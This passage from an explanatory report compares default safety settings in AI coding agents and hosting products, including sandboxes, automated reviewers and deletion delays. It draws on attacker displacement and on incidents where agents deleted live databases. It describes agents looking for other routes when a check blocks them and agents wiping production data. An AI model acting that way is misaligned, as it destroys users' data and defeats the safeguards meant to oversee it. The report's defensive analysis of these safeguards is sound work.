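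GitHub's block appears to have reduced leaks of the secrets it can recognise, even though total leaks rose by 25% in 2024. The block recognises secrets by their pattern. Leaks of OpenAI keys and GitHub App keys, which begin with fixed letters, fell sharply after the change, while leaks of MongoDB and MySQL passwords, which have no fixed pattern, did not. Developers published both kinds of secret on the same website in the same months, so a general improvement in their habits would not explain the difference. GitGuardian sells its own tool for finding secrets, so it has little reason to overstate how well GitHub's works.

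The result has one awkward exception. Google's keys also have a recognisable pattern, and leaks of those increased.

### When a blocked failure moves elsewhere

Criminals who could no longer rely on macros changed their methods. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that between October 2021 and June 2022, campaigns using container files (which hold other files) and Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. Campaigns using shortcuts alone rose by 1,675%.

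Container files helped attackers because the block depends on a mark that Windows puts on files from the internet. Office blocks macros in marked documents, but if an attacker packs a document in a container, the container gets the mark and the document inside may not. Instead of a document, other attackers packed a shortcut that starts the harmful program.

This is displacement, where a measure closes one route and the harm arrives by another. Proofpoint's percentages don't show how much of the benefit was lost, since a rise of 1,675% could mean going from 4 campaigns to 71 or from 40 to 710. The block still made attacks harder to plan. A year later, Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* reported that criminals were still experimenting and had no reliable technique that all of them used.

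Blocking an accident should be less likely to shift the failure elsewhere than blocking an attack, because nobody is trying to cause the accident. If GitHub stops a developer from publishing an OpenAI key by mistake, the developer has no reason to publish a database password instead, and GitGuardian saw no sign that GitHub's block affected leaks of those passwords. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), leaks of keys for AI services still rose by 81% in 2025, to 1,275,105, and keys from newer AI companies are much more likely to get past the block. The increase seems to come from developers adopting new services faster than GitHub learns to recognise their keys, rather than from blocked leaks moving elsewhere.

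AI agents fall somewhere between criminals and careless developers. An agent is rarely trying to destroy data, but when something blocks its task, it may look for another way to finish, as the one at PocketOS did. Anthropic describes this as normal operation for Claude Code. When the automated check blocks a risky action, Claude "looks for another route".

A refusal leaves the agent with an unfinished task and an obstacle to get around, but Railway's delay does not. If this reasoning is right, defaults that make an action reversible should cause less displacement than defaults that forbid it.

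### What agent products do by default in late 2026

The table lists the default settings for new users. Railway hosts databases and the other three products include an agent, so the products control different parts of the problem.

| Product | Do commands run without approval? | Is there a sandbox? | Are live and test databases separate? | Can the owner undo a deletion? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
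| Replit | Yes, on the test database; the agent cannot change the live one | The database restriction does part of this job | Yes, once the user publishes the app | For seven days after removing a live database |
| Railway | Yes, if the request carries a valid key | Not applicable | The customer can set up separate environments | For 48 hours after deleting a volume |
| Cursor | Yes, if they are known to be safe, run in the sandbox or pass an automated review | Yes, for most terminal commands | Depends on the user's own setup | Depends on the database host |
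| Claude Code | Yes, if they pass an automated check | Optional | Depends on the user's own setup | Depends on the database host |

**Replit** acted quickest. Within 72 hours of the SaaStr database deletion in July 2025, its chief executive announced separate development and production databases, easier restoration and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the separation was first released in beta. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent can now access live data only through a read-only copy.

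Existing applications took longer to move, although SaaStr had reported a promise that this would happen automatically. When a user copied an application under Replit's old system, the copy kept using the original's database. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after the SaaStr deletion. If an application uses the older type of database, its owner still has to switch on a separate live database when publishing.

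The agent can still affect live data indirectly. If it removes a column from the test database, publishing the application removes the same column from the live one. Replit flags changes that could delete data and waits for the user's approval, so this protection again depends on the user reading the request.

**Railway** extended its delay to API deletions in the week of the PocketOS incident in April 2026, and Abdelwahab writes that it now delays the deletion of backups too. He also promised to review how customers choose a key's permissions. The delay covers the deletion of a storage volume, but not changes to the data inside it. One customer who had wiped a live database with a database command asked Railway for the kind of help PocketOS had received. The reply, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, was that these were "two very different scenarios".

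Another customer with the same problem learned that Railway makes no restorable snapshots unless users set up backups themselves (persone950, in *Database Recovery*). The Replit agent erased Lemkin's records with commands inside the database, and Railway's current 48-hour delay would not bring back records erased that way. Backups turned on by default would cover this case, though Railway or its customers would have to pay for the storage.

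Tom's Hardware noted that **Cursor** had made no announcement comparable to Railway's when PocketOS got its data back. At the time, Cursor's protection for files outside a project did not apply to terminal commands, and Cursor had no sandbox on Windows. The company explained this in the forum thread *Critical incident* after an agent deleted a user's Documents folder.

Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) records that by 23 June 2026, two months after the PocketOS deletion, Cursor had a new default called Auto-review. It runs commands known to be safe, puts others in a sandbox when it can, and has a classifier review the rest. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, an agent in the sandbox can change files in its project but has no network access unless the user's settings allow it.

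The PocketOS agent sent its deletion request over the internet, so this sandbox would have stopped it. But some commands need full access and bypass the sandbox. Cursor's documentation describes the classifier as a best-effort guardrail, not a hard security boundary.

Anthropic loosened a default in Claude Code, which used to ask before it changed a file or ran a command. In March 2026 Anthropic offered a preview of "auto mode", in which an automated check replaces most of these questions, and in August it announced that auto mode would become the default (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that the change applied to Pro, Max and Team customers from 14 August. In late October Anthropic extended the default to new sessions in most Claude apps.

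A few actions still need approval. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that no mode automatically approves deleting certain critical folders, although users who bypass all other checks can turn off this one too.

Cursor and Anthropic adopted similar defaults within two months of each other. Other companies have been slower to follow. The data company Snowflake's agent still prompts the user before any action that could have side effects, and offers an automatic mode only as a preview (Snowflake's *Permission modes*). Neither Cursor nor Claude Code can guarantee the separation that Replit provides, because both work with whatever database the user connects.

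Many agents reach databases and other services through small programs that follow a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of these programs, estimates that 6.8% are exposed without authentication. Common templates make them accept connections from any address and switch authentication off, a mistake similar to the one MongoDB made more than a decade ago. The paper recommends accepting only local connections unless the user decides otherwise, as MongoDB eventually did.

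### The case against strict defaults

A strict default slows users down, and some users will remove it. Anthropic makes this argument for auto mode in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reporting that some people escape approval fatigue by starting Claude Code with an option that switches off every permission prompt. The sandbox is a safer way to avoid the prompts, but Anthropic calls it "high-maintenance" because users have to configure it for each new capability.

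On this view a looser default can prevent more harm than a strict one, because more people leave it on:

harm prevented = share of users who keep the setting × share of harmful actions it stops

Suppose a strict default stops 95% of harmful actions, but 30% of users switch it off. It then prevents 66.5% of the harm. A looser check that misses 17% of harmful actions, the rate Anthropic reported for its automatic reviewer, prevents about 79% if only 5% of users switch it off. In this example, the looser check, which is Anthropic's choice, prevents more harm than the strict default if more than 17% of users switch the strict one off. These opt-out figures are invented, but vendors can see the real ones and would settle much of the argument by publishing them.

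Anthropic reports that auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review in its own testing. But the manual reviewers were tired or hurried people, and a sandbox might do better than either. Willison argued in March 2026 that agents should run in a sandbox by default, because fixed limits on files and network connections are more reliable than a model's judgement. Cursor's default is meant to provide both safety and fewer approval prompts, since a command that can't reach anything important doesn't need approval. This works only if few commands have to leave the sandbox.

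Users have also resisted new defaults over consent, as well as speed. Cursor showed existing users a checkbox that switched them to Auto-review. In *Run mode not respected*, Paul_Boudreaux complained that it had changed his settings everywhere without proper consent, and Cursor replied that the nudge was intentional. A safer default needs to reach existing installations, but switching users this way can also override a stricter setting that somebody chose on purpose. A supplier could avoid this by changing only settings that users had never touched.

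Replit's users had a more practical objection. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user accepts the reasons for separate databases but finds them "a little annoying" during active development and asks for the old arrangement. Others suggest pointing the live application at the test database, where the agent can change anything. A user who does this chooses to give the agent the same access to live data that it had in Lemkin's case.

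A strict default sometimes causes almost no disruption, and suppliers can check this in advance. In Datadog's 2024 data, only 32% of the servers rented from Amazon enforced the stricter way of handing out keys, but 70% had used only that method for two weeks. Amazon or its customers could therefore have enforced it on more than a third of all servers without breaking anything. A database host could check its access keys in the same way, withdraw the permission to delete from every key that has never used it, and give owners a simple way to ask for it back. This rule would probably have removed that permission from Crane's web-domain key before the agent found it.
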